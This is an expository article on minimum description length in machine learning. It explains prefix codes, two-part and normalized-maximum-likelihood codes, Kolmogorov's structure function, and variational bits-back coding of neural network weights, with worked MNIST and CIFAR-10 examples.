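# Two-part and prequential description lengths as measures of what a neural network has learned

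## What does the length of a message have to do with learning?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a method from statistics and information theory for choosing between explanations of a dataset. It scores each explanation by the number of bits needed to send the data, without error, to someone who doesn't have them. The score includes the bits that describe the explanation itself, and the best explanation is the one with the lowest score. The number of bits a code needs to send the data without error is its codelength.

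Regularity connects codelength with learning. Peter Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no discernible order, and a code that exploits this imbalance needs roughly 7,200 bits. Someone who notices the pattern in a string can send it in fewer bits and better predict how it continues, and MDL treats these as the same achievement.

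Several people arrived at the idea separately. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed that the ultimate model of a sequence is the shortest computer program that prints it, and Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently introduced the same measure in the following years. No algorithm can find that shortest program for every sequence, so the measure is only an ideal. In 1968 Chris Wallace and David Boulton, unaware of Kolmogorov's measure, published a related, practical method, the origin of what Wallace's school calls minimum message length. MDL itself began with Jorma Rissanen. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) credits his 1978 paper with coining the name and introducing the two-part code, which sends a model first and then the data encoded with the model's help. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed his "prequential" approach, which judges a forecaster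 by predictions made one at a time, each before the outcome is known. Rissanen used the matching code in the same year, encoding each item with a model fitted to the items already sent. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) then applied MDL to neural networks.

### The sender and the receiver

Hinton and van Camp imagine a sender who sees both the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who sees only the inputs. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses the same setup and calls them Alice and Bob. Suppose the data are the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Alice and Bob both have the images, in the same order. Only Alice has the labels, the list of which digit each image shows, and she wants Bob to have an exact copy of that list.

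Bob already has the images, so they add nothing to the length of the message. The codelength therefore measures only what the labels add to the images, which is what a classifier has to learn. Before Alice looks at the labels, she and Bob may agree on anything they like, such as a code, a network architecture, a training procedure, or the seed of a random number generator. The message has to include anything that depends on the labels. Nobody ever sends such a message, since, as Grünwald stresses, MDL requires only the lengths of codewords, not the codewords themselves.

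### From probabilities to bits and back

An efficient code gives short codewords to common symbols and long ones to rare symbols. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon showed that a symbol with probability p should take about log₂(1/p) bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit.

| Letter | Probability p | log₂(1/p) | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
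| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

This code averages 1.75 bits per letter. Giving every letter a codeword of the same length (00, 01, 10, 11) would take 2.

No codeword in the table is the beginning of another. Codes with this property are called prefix codes, and they let the receiver tell where each codeword stops without commas or pauses: 011010 can only mean ACB. The property has a price. Once 0 stands for A, no other codeword may begin with 0, and half of all possible bit strings are gone. A codeword of length L uses up a share 2⁻ᴸ of the possible strings. The shares of different codewords cannot overlap, so they add up to at most 1:

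2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + 2^(−L₃) + … ≤ 1

This is Kraft's inequality. Shannon's code has lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, and its shares add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no codeword can be added. A code with lengths 1, 2, 2 and 3 cannot exist because it would need 9/8 of the available strings.

The shares in Kraft's inequality are positive numbers that sum to at most 1, so they form a probability distribution (if the sum is less than 1, an imaginary outcome that never occurs can take the remainder). In this sense any code is a probability distribution. Choosing the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 amounts to assuming that the letters occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If that assumption is wrong, the messages can be longer than necessary. On a source that emits all four letters equally often, Shannon's code averages 2.25 bits per letter, compared with 2 for the plain two-bit code.

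Shannon's construction also turns any set of probabilities into a prefix code, in which a symbol with probability p gets a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number. If labels were coded one at a time, a label with probability 0.9 would take a full bit instead of about 0.15. Treating the entire list of labels as one long symbol means that rounding happens only once and adds at most one bit to the total. Blier and Ollivier, like most of the literature, ignore that bit, so codelengths need not be whole numbers.

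### The training loss as a codelength

A neural network that classifies images outputs, for each image x, a probability for every possible label y. If Alice and Bob hold the same network, they can use its probabilities as their code, and the list of n labels costs

log₂(1/p(y₁|x₁)) + log₂(1/p(y₂|x₂)) + … + log₂(1/p(yₙ|xₙ)) bits.

This sum is the total cross-entropy loss, which standard classifier training minimizes. Training software usually reports the average over examples and uses natural logarithms, so the codelength in bits is the reported loss times n, divided by 0.693. An average loss of 0.1 on the 60,000 MNIST labels corresponds to about 8,700 bits.

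The codelength depends on the network's confidence as well as its accuracy. A true label takes about a seventieth of a bit to encode if the network gave it a probability of 0.99, and a full bit if the network gave it 0.5. If the network gave nearly all the probability to another label and only 0.001 to the true one, the true label takes about 10 bits. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore have quite different codelengths.

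The natural baseline is the uniform code, which gives all K possible labels equal probability and so uses log₂ K bits per label. With ten classes that is 3.32 bits, so the 60,000 MNIST labels take 199 kbits (thousands of bits). The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, take 166 kbits. The uniform code involves no learning, and Blier and Ollivier use it as a sanity check on every other code.

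If the classes are equally common, a code can get below the baseline only by using the images. Blier and Ollivier note that no code can save more, on average, than the mutual information between inputs and labels, which is how much seeing an image reduces the uncertainty about its label. A code that sends the MNIST labels in well under 199 kbits is therefore evidence that the images predict the labels, and the saving gives a lower estimate of how strongly they do.

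### Why a family of models is not yet a code

The formula above assumes that Bob has Alice's network, but he does not, and he cannot train it without the labels. They can agree on an architecture beforehand, but an architecture is a family of models, one for each setting of the weights. Alice can search this family for the model that best fits her labels, but that model's loss is not a codelength, because Bob does not know which model she chose.

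Kraft's inequality lets us work out how much is missing. Take two tosses of a coin, and let the family consist of all coins, fair or biased. For two heads, the best-fitting coin always lands heads and gives the outcome probability 1, and likewise for two tails. For one head and one tail, in either order, the best fit is a fair coin, which gives 1/4. The four probabilities add up to 2.5, which is more than 1, so no code can have the lengths they imply. Dividing each by 2.5 gives a valid distribution and adds log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits, to the code length of every outcome. Grünwald and Roos call this extra length the complexity of the family. For coins it grows slowly with the number of tosses, reaching about 5 bits for a thousand.

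For neural networks this surcharge can be enormous. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. If a family of networks can fit every labelling with near certainty, each of the Kⁿ possible lists of labels has a best-fitting member that gives it a probability close to 1. These probabilities add up to about Kⁿ, so the surcharge is about n log₂ K bits, the length of the uniform code. Dividing each probability by the sum therefore removes any saving the network could have provided, whether the labels are those of real digits or meaningless.

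A useful code for networks must favour some members of the family over others. In MDL theory, a single distribution represents the whole family, and Grünwald and Roos list several ways to build one, including the two-part code and the prequential code. The choice between them affects the codelength, and the effect is large for neural networks.

### Random labels cannot be compressed

No choice of code helps when the labels are random. Suppose each of the n labels is replaced by a random draw from the K classes. There are N = Kⁿ possible lists, all equally likely, and the uniform code spends log₂ N bits on each. Now fix any other code before anyone has seen the labels, and count the lists that it shortens by at least d bits, where d is at least 1. Each of these lists has a codeword of at most log₂ N − d bits, which contributes at least 2ᵈ/N to the sum in Kraft's inequality. That sum is at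 most 1, so there are at most N/2ᵈ such lists. The other lists also need codewords, which add to the same sum, so the code shortens fewer than a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of all lists by d bits or more.

For random labels, that fraction is also a probability. The chance of saving 20 bits is less than one in a million, and the chance of saving one percent of the 199 kbits for a random labelling of MNIST is less than about one in 10⁶⁰⁰. The argument holds however the code works, even if it uses the images and a network of any size. Blier and Ollivier give a version that is looser by one bit and covers every computer program that can print the labels from the inputs.

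The argument requires that the code be fixed before the labels are known. Grünwald points out that once the data are known, anyone can design a code that sends them as the single digit 1. But Bob would not know what the digit stood for.

Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on true labels and on random ones. One network, a reduced version of the Inception architecture with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and 85.75% accuracy on unseen test images. With random labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% in training but only 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a modest factor. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images and 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

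The result undermined a familiar explanation of why large networks do well on new data, which is that training reaches only simple models despite the networks' many weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the reachable models were simple, random labels should have produced a high training error, and they did not. Measures of how flexible a model family is do not explain the performance on new data either, because they are the same whether the labels are true or random.

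A codelength depends on the labels, so it can differ between the two runs. In both runs the final training loss is close to zero, so Alice could send the labels using almost no additional bits if Bob already had the trained network. For the random labels, the counting argument shows that the total cannot fall noticeably below 166 kbits. Any description of the trained network from which Bob could recover those labels must therefore be about that long, which means the network has stored them. The argument sets no such lower bound for the true labels, but it doesn't guarantee a short total either, and someone has to find a code that achieves one.

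Blier and Ollivier compared true and random labels on MNIST, training a small network to minimize a codelength that includes the information in the weights. With true labels, the total codelength was shorter than the uniform code's, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the uniform code's length, and the weights held no information about the labels. The same network had fit random labels under ordinary training, but when the codelength included the weights, storing a label in them made the message no shorter than sending the label directly.

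## How does a two-part code tell a rule from a lookup table?

The two-part code is the simplest way to turn a family of models into a code. If Alice's message spends L(H) bits on a model H (the model part) and L(D | H) bits on the data D encoded with its help (the data part), the codelength is

L(D) = min_H [ L(H) + L(D | H) ],

where the minimum runs over all models in the family. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, write the formula for the situation described above, in which Alice and Bob already share the inputs. The data part is then the model's total loss on the labels, in bits. An extra bit in the model part is worth sending only if it removes more than one bit from the data part.

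### A rule with thirty exceptions

Suppose the inputs are 1,000 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, and each has a label of 0 or 1. The uniform code sends the labels in 1,000 bits. A lookup table also takes 1,000 bits, one for each input, and Bob needs nothing else to recover the labels.

Now suppose Alice finds a rule that she can describe in 60 bits and that gets 970 of the labels right. Bob can apply the rule to the inputs himself, but he has to know which 30 answers to flip. Alice first sends the number of exceptions, which is between 0 and 1,000 and so takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. Then she sends which cases they are. There are "1,000 choose 30" possible sets of 30 cases, so she numbers the sets in an agreed order and sends the number of the right one, which takes about 191 bits.

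| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule | 60 |
| How many exceptions | 10 |
| Which cases they are | 191 |
| Total | 261 |

The rule saves 739 bits over the table. By the counting argument above, the chance that random labels would allow a saving this large is below 2⁻⁷³⁹, so the rule captures a regularity in these labels.

Each exception takes almost 7 bits to encode on average, while the table uses one bit per label. The rule's code is shorter only because it has few exceptions. With about 350 exceptions, it would be no shorter than the table, even though the rule would still get 65% of the labels right.

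### What happens when the labels are random

If the labels are random coin tosses instead, a rule that Alice fixed beforehand gets about 500 of them wrong, and specifying which 500 takes 995 bits. Adding 10 bits for the number of exceptions and 60 for the rule brings the message to 1,065 bits, which is longer than the table.

Alice may look for a rule that happens to fit the labels better. At most 2⁶⁰ rules have a 60-bit description, and she can try them all. Any particular rule has a chance of about 2⁻⁶⁰ of making 362 errors or fewer on coin-toss labels, so the best of the 2⁶⁰ should make about 362. Listing those errors takes 939 bits, which brings the total to 1,009. Her search shortened the list of exceptions by 56 bits, but she needs 60 bits to tell Bob which rule she chose.

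A larger search doesn't help either. Choosing among 2ᵐ rules can shorten the list of exceptions by about m bits through luck alone, but naming the chosen rule takes m bits. If Alice searches rules of 1,000 bits, she will find one that makes no errors, but it will be as long as the lookup table.

### The total does not fix the split

The two sets of labels have clearly different codelengths, 261 bits and about 1,000 bits. The minimum codelength alone doesn't justify reading the length of the model part as the amount Alice has learned, because the same bits can often be encoded in either part.

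The lookup table can be treated as a 1,000-bit model with no errors, which leaves the data part empty, or as an empty rule that predicts nothing, with all 1,000 labels listed as exceptions at one bit each. Both messages are 1,000 bits long, but Alice has learned 1,000 bits about the labels in the first case and nothing in the second.

Alice could also append the list of exceptions to the 60-bit rule and present the result as a more intricate rule that is right every time. The model part would then be 261 bits and the data part zero.

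A second minimization solves this by choosing, among the models whose total length is at or near the minimum, the one with the shortest model part. For random labels this is the empty rule, and for the other labels it is the 60-bit rule without its list. The exceptions end up in the data part because moving them into the model never shortens the message. Grünwald traces this way of choosing a model to Kolmogorov, whose approach to statistics started from separating structure from noise.

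### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov's version applies to a single string x and does not use probability. A model is a finite set S of strings that contains x. The message describes S and then gives the position of x in a list of the members, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The description of S takes K(S) bits, the length of the shortest program that prints the whole list and halts.

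The rule with its exceptions fits this form if S contains every labelling that disagrees with the rule in exactly 30 places. To describe S, Alice sends the rule and the number 30, which together take 70 bits. The position of the true labelling within S takes the remaining 191 bits. The number of exceptions is now part of the model because Bob needs it to list S.

The structure function gives, for each budget of α bits, the size of the smallest affordable set that contains x:

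h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

Kolmogorov left only a short abstract about the structure function h_x, from 1974. Vereshchagin and Vitányi later worked out its properties in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. Describing a set S that contains x and then giving x's position in S is one way to print x, so this two-part message cannot be noticeably shorter than K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. The graph of h_x therefore never falls noticeably below the line K(x) − α, which they call the sufficiency line. A set on that line gives a two-part message as short as the shortest program for x and is called a sufficient statistic.

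A string x usually has many sufficient sets. Alice can get a new one from any other by cutting its list of members in half and keeping the half that contains x. She uses one more bit on the model, to specify which half she kept, and one bit less on the position of x in the list. If she continues, she ends with a set whose only member is x, and the model then contains every detail of x. The minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient set with the shortest description, and the length of that description is the sophistication of x.

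The term "sophistication" comes from Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan. In a passage reproduced in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), they define it as the size of the part of an object that describes its structure. Their models were total functions, meaning programs that halt on every input. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) calls the version given here set-sophistication. The choice of model class matters little because, as *Meaningful Information* notes, Kolmogorov pointed out that finite sets and computable probability distributions give the same results up to a logarithmic term.

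Three strings of 1,000 labels show how the measure behaves. Assume that 0s and 1s are about equally common in each and that no description shorter than 60 bits captures any part of the rule.

| Labels | Shortest description | Sophistication | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | about 1,000 | near 0 | about 1,000 |
| The 60-bit rule, no exceptions | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The 60-bit rule, 30 exceptions | 261 | 70 | 191 |

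For the coin tosses, the set of all strings of 1,000 bits is already sufficient, and a very short program lists it, so the graph starts on the sufficiency line and follows it down. For the rule without exceptions, h_x stays near 1,000 until the budget reaches 60 bits, then drops to zero. For the rule with exceptions, it drops at about 70 bits, but only to 191, and then falls by one bit for every bit added to the model until it reaches zero at 261. The bits added over that last stretch encode only noise, which is how Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe overfitting.

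A picture of rain illustrates the difference between the two kinds of information. A sender with little capacity can transmit only that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. Every drop will differ from the original, but the receiver's picture will serve just as well.

A set can contain x and still explain it poorly. The set of all strings of length 100,000 contains the string of 100,000 zeros, but that string is very untypical of the set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi measure this by the randomness deficiency, log₂|S| − K(x | S), which is the number of bits Alice could save, when Bob already has S, by exploiting something special about x instead of sending its position in the list. They prove that, at every budget α, a set that minimizes the two-part length also minimizes this deficiency, up to terms that are logarithmic in the length of x. The result applies to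 the individual string x and requires no assumption about where it came from.

Those logarithmic terms are small for a long string. But for 1,000 labels, log₂ n is about 10 bits, as many as it takes to encode the number of exceptions, so the difference between a sophistication of 60 and one of 70 isn't meaningful. A larger difficulty is that no program can compute the structure function. A search can keep finding shorter descriptions and smaller sets, but we can't tell when it has found the best ones.

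Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that strings of high sophistication exist, but no formal system can prove that a particular string is one of them. A theorem of Chaitin's implies that every formal proof system has a constant L such that the system never proves that a particular string's complexity exceeds L. Proving that a string has high sophistication would prove that its complexity exceeds L, so the system cannot do that either. They put L at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, while the largest AI models hold terabytes. They attribute this problem mainly to definitions that allow programs unlimited running time, and they propose a measure for learners with limited computing power.

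### The choice of description language

The figure of 60 bits in the example is arbitrary, because it depends on the language in which Alice and Bob agreed to describe rules. Grünwald treats this as the main defect of the two-part code, which he therefore calls "crude" MDL. Once a model assigns probabilities, log₂(1/p) is the only reasonable length for the data part, but there is no corresponding formula for the model part.

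The choice of description language can change the result drastically. Suppose the rule is that the label is 1 when the input contains an odd number of 1s. A programmer can write this in one line. But suppose Alice and Bob had agreed to describe rules as decision trees, which test one bit of the input at a time and give a label at the end of each branch. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a branch can hardly ever stop before it has tested all ten bits. The tree therefore needs close to one leaf for every input, each with its own label, which makes it effectively a lookup table. Labels that follow a one-line rule then count as about 1,000 bits of noise. Grünwald accepts that noise in MDL is whatever the models under consideration fail to compress, and that a different set of models might still compress it.

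A minimal safeguard is to use the same code for models at every sample size. If Alice could choose a new code for each sample size n, she could choose one that encodes only the 2ⁿ lookup tables, all at the same length. The two-part code would then select a table that fits perfectly, however much data she had. Grünwald reports that with one fixed code, even an arbitrary one, two-part MDL finds the true source of the data for a wide variety of models, provided that such a source exists and has a finite description, and that the sample is large enough. The sample size needed depends on the code, so two sensible codes may still select different rules at 1,000 labels.

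A short total is strong evidence of some regularity, but it does not guarantee that the selected rule is the best predictor. Most versions of MDL for classification amount to counting a rule's errors, as the example does. Grünwald and a colleague constructed cases in which such a method keeps selecting an overly complex rule, however much data it receives, and that rule predicts worse than a simpler one would.

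The classic reply to the charge of arbitrariness is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in any other, if an interpreter precedes them. The shortest descriptions of a string in two such languages therefore differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. This constant becomes negligible with enough data, but it may not be with 1,000 labels. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, the description lengths could differ by twice the length of the uniform code and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to the decision trees above, since a language of trees that only test input bits is not general-purpose.

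### Normalized maximum likelihood

Later MDL theory stopped describing individual models. A two-part code is wasteful in any case, because many models can reproduce the same labels when each is combined with its own list of exceptions. The code reserves a message for each combination, but Alice only ever uses the shortest.

The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code avoids this by merging the family into a single distribution. It does for any family what the previous section did for two coin tosses, dividing each dataset's best-fit probability by the sum of all of them:

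P_NML(D) = P(D | best fit to D) / Σ_D′ P(D′ | best fit to D′).

When the data are labels for known inputs, the sum runs over all possible labellings of those inputs. The code adds the logarithm of this sum, which is the complexity of the family, to the loss of the family's best-fitting member.

A code's regret on a dataset is its codelength minus the loss of the best-fitting member of the family. NML has the same regret on every dataset, and no code has a smaller worst-case regret. *Theory as data compression* (2026) calls this property minimax optimality. It holds because the probabilities in any code sum to at most 1, so a code that differs from NML must give some dataset a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that dataset is larger than NML's. The NML codelength doesn't depend on a description language or on how the family is parameterized.

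The complexity term is the logarithm of the number of models that could be distinguished using the data. For a family of M models, it approaches log₂ M as data accumulate, because each model becomes distinguishable from all the others. With little data it can be far smaller. A family of 2⁶⁰ rules has a complexity of at most 60 bits, but on ten inputs it has at most 10 bits, because ten binary labels can form only 1,024 different lists and most of the rules must produce the same list as another rule.

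NML can also replace the 201 bits that Alice used for the exceptions, if we treat the rule's successes and failures as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Coding the 1,000 outcomes with the best-fitting coin, which fails 3% of the time, takes 194.4 bits. The complexity of the family of coins adds 5.3 bits, for a total of 199.7. Alice's own method, which gives the number of exceptions and then their positions, took 200.6. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, study this kind of code, which they call enumerative. They report that it compresses better than NML and suggest that it might replace NML in practice for such data. Which code is shorter depends on the number of exceptions. The enumerative code is 0.7 bits shorter than NML with 500 exceptions and 0.9 bits longer with 30. In Alice's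 example, the way of coding the exceptions therefore hardly matters, but the choice of language for describing the rule can change the result.

NML still leaves part of that choice open, because someone has to decide which family to use. A family of decision trees will miss the odd-number rule under NML too. If the family includes rules of every length, it can fit any labelling, and its complexity rises to the full 1,000 bits. The usual solution is to divide it into smaller families, for instance by rule length, use NML within each, and send the index of the chosen family first. This is again a two-part code, and someone has to choose the code for the index. Grünwald concedes this but considers the remaining freedom "infinitely milder" than the freedom to encode single models in any way one likes.

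### The price of a parameter

Many families have continuous parameters, and an exact real number would take infinitely many bits to send, so Alice has to round. Finer rounding lengthens the model part, and coarser rounding worsens the fit, which lengthens the data part.

The error rate in the example shows where the balance lies. There are 1,001 possible counts, and sending the exact one takes 10 bits. Most of that precision is wasted if the rate serves only to set the coin's probabilities. A code built for 35 errors instead of 30 would lengthen the data part by only about half a bit. In general, n observations determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so there are roughly √n values worth distinguishing, and naming one of them takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000 this is 5 bits instead of 10. With d parameters the codelength becomes

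log₂(1/P(D | best fit)) + (d/2) log₂ n,

plus terms that do not grow with n. Rissanen derived this from a two-part code in his 1978 paper. In the same year Gideon Schwarz reached the same expression from Bayesian statistics, where it is known as the Bayesian information criterion.

The NML code leads to the same leading term, which is reassuring, because the (d/2) log₂ n then owes nothing to a particular way of rounding. The expansion of the complexity also supplies what the short formula omits:

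complexity ≈ (d/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in the parameters θ. For a coin the expression comes to ½ log₂ n + 0.33, or 5.3 bits at n = 1,000. (Grünwald's tutorial prints −2.67 in place of 0.33, because it uses the inverse of the Fisher information.)

The integral captures differences in flexibility that a count of parameters misses. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two laws from psychophysics, Stevens' and Fechner's, which relate the intensity of a stimulus such as light to how strong it seems. Each law has two parameters. The experimenters generated small samples from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of trials. The (d/2) log₂ n term is the same for both laws, so using it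 alone would have favoured Stevens' law in all of those trials. The full complexity term is larger for Stevens' law because that law is more flexible.

The formula holds only if the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, the integral is finite, and the best-fitting parameters stay away from the edge of their allowed range. The number of parameters, d, must also be much smaller than the number of observations, n. Dean Foster and Robert Stine showed that when d is close to n, each further parameter adds far less than ½ log₂ n bits to the complexity.

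Neural networks are far from meeting this last condition. The reduced Inception network has 1.65 million weights and was trained on 50,000 labels, so the formula would give ½ log₂ 50,000, or 7.8 bits, per weight. The total would be almost 13 million bits, about 78 times the length of the uniform code.

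## What does it cost to send a neural network's weights?

Networks have too many weights for the ½ log₂ n rule, but Alice can still send the weights. The simplest way is to copy them as the computer stores them, usually at 32 bits each. A network with a million weights then has a model part of 32 million bits, nearly 200 times the 166 kbits that the uniform code needs for the labels of CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier list a larger network that reaches 92.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and takes 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as many as the uniform code.

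A better fit cannot make up for this, because the data part cannot fall below zero bits. To beat the uniform code on CIFAR-10, Alice must send both parts in fewer than 166 kbits. The reduced Inception network has 1.65 million weights, which leaves at most about a tenth of a bit per weight, so a useful code must send most of the weights using almost no bits.

### Pruning, quantization and random subspaces

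Engineers had been shrinking networks for years, mainly to run them on small devices such as phones. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero and retrains the rest, so Alice only has to send the positions and values of the remaining weights. Quantization rounds those weights to a small set of shared values, so each weight takes only a few bits. In results that Blier and Ollivier collected in 2018, a compressed network for MNIST took 400,000 bits and one for CIFAR-10 took 14 million bits, with test accuracies no lower than those of uncompressed networks. Despite these large savings, the two model parts are still 2 and 83 times as long as the uniform code.

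Training in a random subspace saves far more. Alice and Bob use a shared random seed to generate starting values θ₀ for all d weights and a random d × k matrix W. Alice trains only a short list φ of k numbers, and the network's weights are θ₀ + Wφ. Bob already has θ₀ and W, so Alice sends only φ. With LeNet, a small image classifier, 290 numbers were enough for 90% test accuracy on MNIST, and 2,900 were enough for 70% on CIFAR-10. At 32 bits per number, the model parts are 9.3 and 92.8 kbits, or 5% and 56% of the uniform code.

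All these figures omit the data part, because the original publications did not always give the final training loss. The omission does not affect the comparison for the pruned and quantized networks, whose weights alone already take more bits than the uniform code, but it matters for the subspace code. Suppose the two subspace networks were as accurate on the training images as on the test images, and Alice lists their errors with the correct labels. On MNIST, the list would add about 47 kbits, for a total of 56, still far below the uniform code's 199. On CIFAR-10, it would add about 92 kbits, for a total of 184, which is longer than the uniform code.

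However, 32 bits of precision is wasteful. Blier and Ollivier note that lower precision could shorten the message, and the number of parameters here is small enough for the ½ log₂ n rule to be a reasonable guide. The rule gives about 8 bits per parameter, which would shrink the CIFAR-10 model part to 23 kbits and the total to about 115 kbits, so even this crude code probably compresses the labels.

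### Sending weights as distributions

Using one precision for all weights is still a compromise, because some weights can change a good deal without affecting the predictions and others cannot. The variational code sets the precision of each weight during training.

Before Alice sees the labels, she and Bob agree on a probability distribution α over the weights, called the prior. Training on the labels gives her a second distribution β, the posterior, which is narrow for weights that must be precise and wide for the others. She draws one set of weights θ from β and sends it with a code based on α. If she rounds to a grid in which each cell has volume δ, a cell has a prior probability of about α(θ)δ, so this takes

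log₂ 1/(α(θ)δ) bits.

She then sends the labels using the network with weights θ. On a fine grid this message is very long, but part of it can also carry other information.

Alice needs random bits to draw θ from β, and she can take them from some other file that she wants to send to Bob, provided that its bits look random. Choosing a cell with probability β(θ)δ uses up log₂ 1/(β(θ)δ) of them. When Bob has decoded the weights and then the labels, he knows everything that Alice used in training. He can repeat the training, obtain β himself, and work out which bits of the file would have made her draw exactly these weights. He has now received that piece of the file at no extra cost, so it is fair to subtract its length from the price of the weights. This is the bits-back argument, which Hinton and van Camp introduced in their 1993 paper. The net cost of the weights is

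log₂ 1/(α(θ)δ) − log₂ 1/(β(θ)δ) = log₂ β(θ)/α(θ).

The grid has dropped out. The average of this quantity over draws from β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior, written KL(β‖α). Adding the average loss on the labels gives the length of the variational code:

L_var = KL(β‖α) + E_θ∼β [ Σᵢ log₂ 1/p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) ].

As an example, a single weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training gives it a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. On a grid with a spacing of 0.001, sending a value drawn from the posterior takes 12.0 bits on average, and Bob gets 8.7 of them back, so sending the weight takes a net 3.3 bits. A grid a thousand times finer adds about 10 bits to both the 12.0 and the 8.7, which leaves the difference unchanged. For a normal posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the net length under this prior is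 ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/0.693 bits.

| Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

If the labels carry no information about a weight, the weight keeps its prior distribution and takes no bits to send. A network with a million weights can therefore have a short model part. Once a weight's posterior is narrow, halving its width adds about one bit to the model part, so training will halve it only if this shortens the code for the labels by more than a bit.

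Every term in L_var can be estimated during training. Blier and Ollivier gave each weight its own mean and standard deviation, drew a set of weights at each step, and minimized L_var by gradient descent. Their best codelengths were about 22 kbits for MNIST and 89 kbits for CIFAR-10, which are 11% and 54% of the uniform code. The MNIST figure comes from the main table of their 2018 paper, which gives 22.2 kbits and a test accuracy of 98.2%. Their text and a second table give 24.1 kbits and 95.5%. The CIFAR-10 codelength is the same throughout the paper, but the accuracy is 66.5% in the main table and 61.6% elsewhere.

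Unlike sending stored weights, the variational code compressed the labels even with the model included in the codelength. But the networks that gave the shortest codes were small, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy was far below the 93% reached by ordinary training. Blier and Ollivier had selected these networks for codelength and tested them with weights drawn at random from the posterior, which gives lower accuracy than using the posterior means.

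### Why random labels leave the weights empty

The variational code also explains why the information in the weights fell to zero when Blier and Ollivier trained a small network on random MNIST labels. They plotted KL(β‖α), which reaches zero only when every weight returns to its prior distribution. Bob could then draw the weights himself without receiving anything from Alice.

Storing random labels in the weights doesn't shorten the message, and with normal distributions it tends to lengthen it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, consider a weight whose sign records one coin toss. If the prior is a single normal distribution centred on zero, a normal posterior that has the right sign 99.9% of the time takes at least 1.7 bits to send, while sending the toss directly takes one bit. A prior with two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, would reduce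 the weight to one bit, the same as sending the toss directly.

### A long code is weak evidence of complexity

If Alice finds a way to send a network in 20 kbits, the network contains at most about 20 kbits of information. If her best attempt takes 20 million bits, a shorter code may still exist. The CIFAR-10 networks that took 428 million and 14 million bits to send had nearly the same test accuracy, and most of the difference in length comes from how compactly they store a solution.

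For the variational code, the excess has an exact expression. Alice could in principle use a Bayesian code, which averages the predictions of all settings of the weights, weighted by the prior. Bayes' rule then gives an exact posterior, and

L_var = L_Bayes + KL(β ‖ exact posterior).

(Blier and Ollivier write the two distributions in the opposite order.) The second term is zero only if β can match the exact posterior. A network's exact posterior is far too complicated to compute, and a separate normal distribution for each weight can approximate it poorly.

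Coding weights with independent distributions can waste bits, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose that only their sum affects the predictions, that each has the standard normal prior, and that the labels fix the sum at zero to within about 0.1. The exact posterior is a long ridge, since one weight can rise if the other falls. The Bayesian code uses 3.8 bits beyond the loss of the best fit. Independent distributions cannot represent the ridge, so each weight's distribution has to be narrow. The best such code uses 6.7 bits beyond the same loss, nearly half of them on precision not needed to fit the labels.

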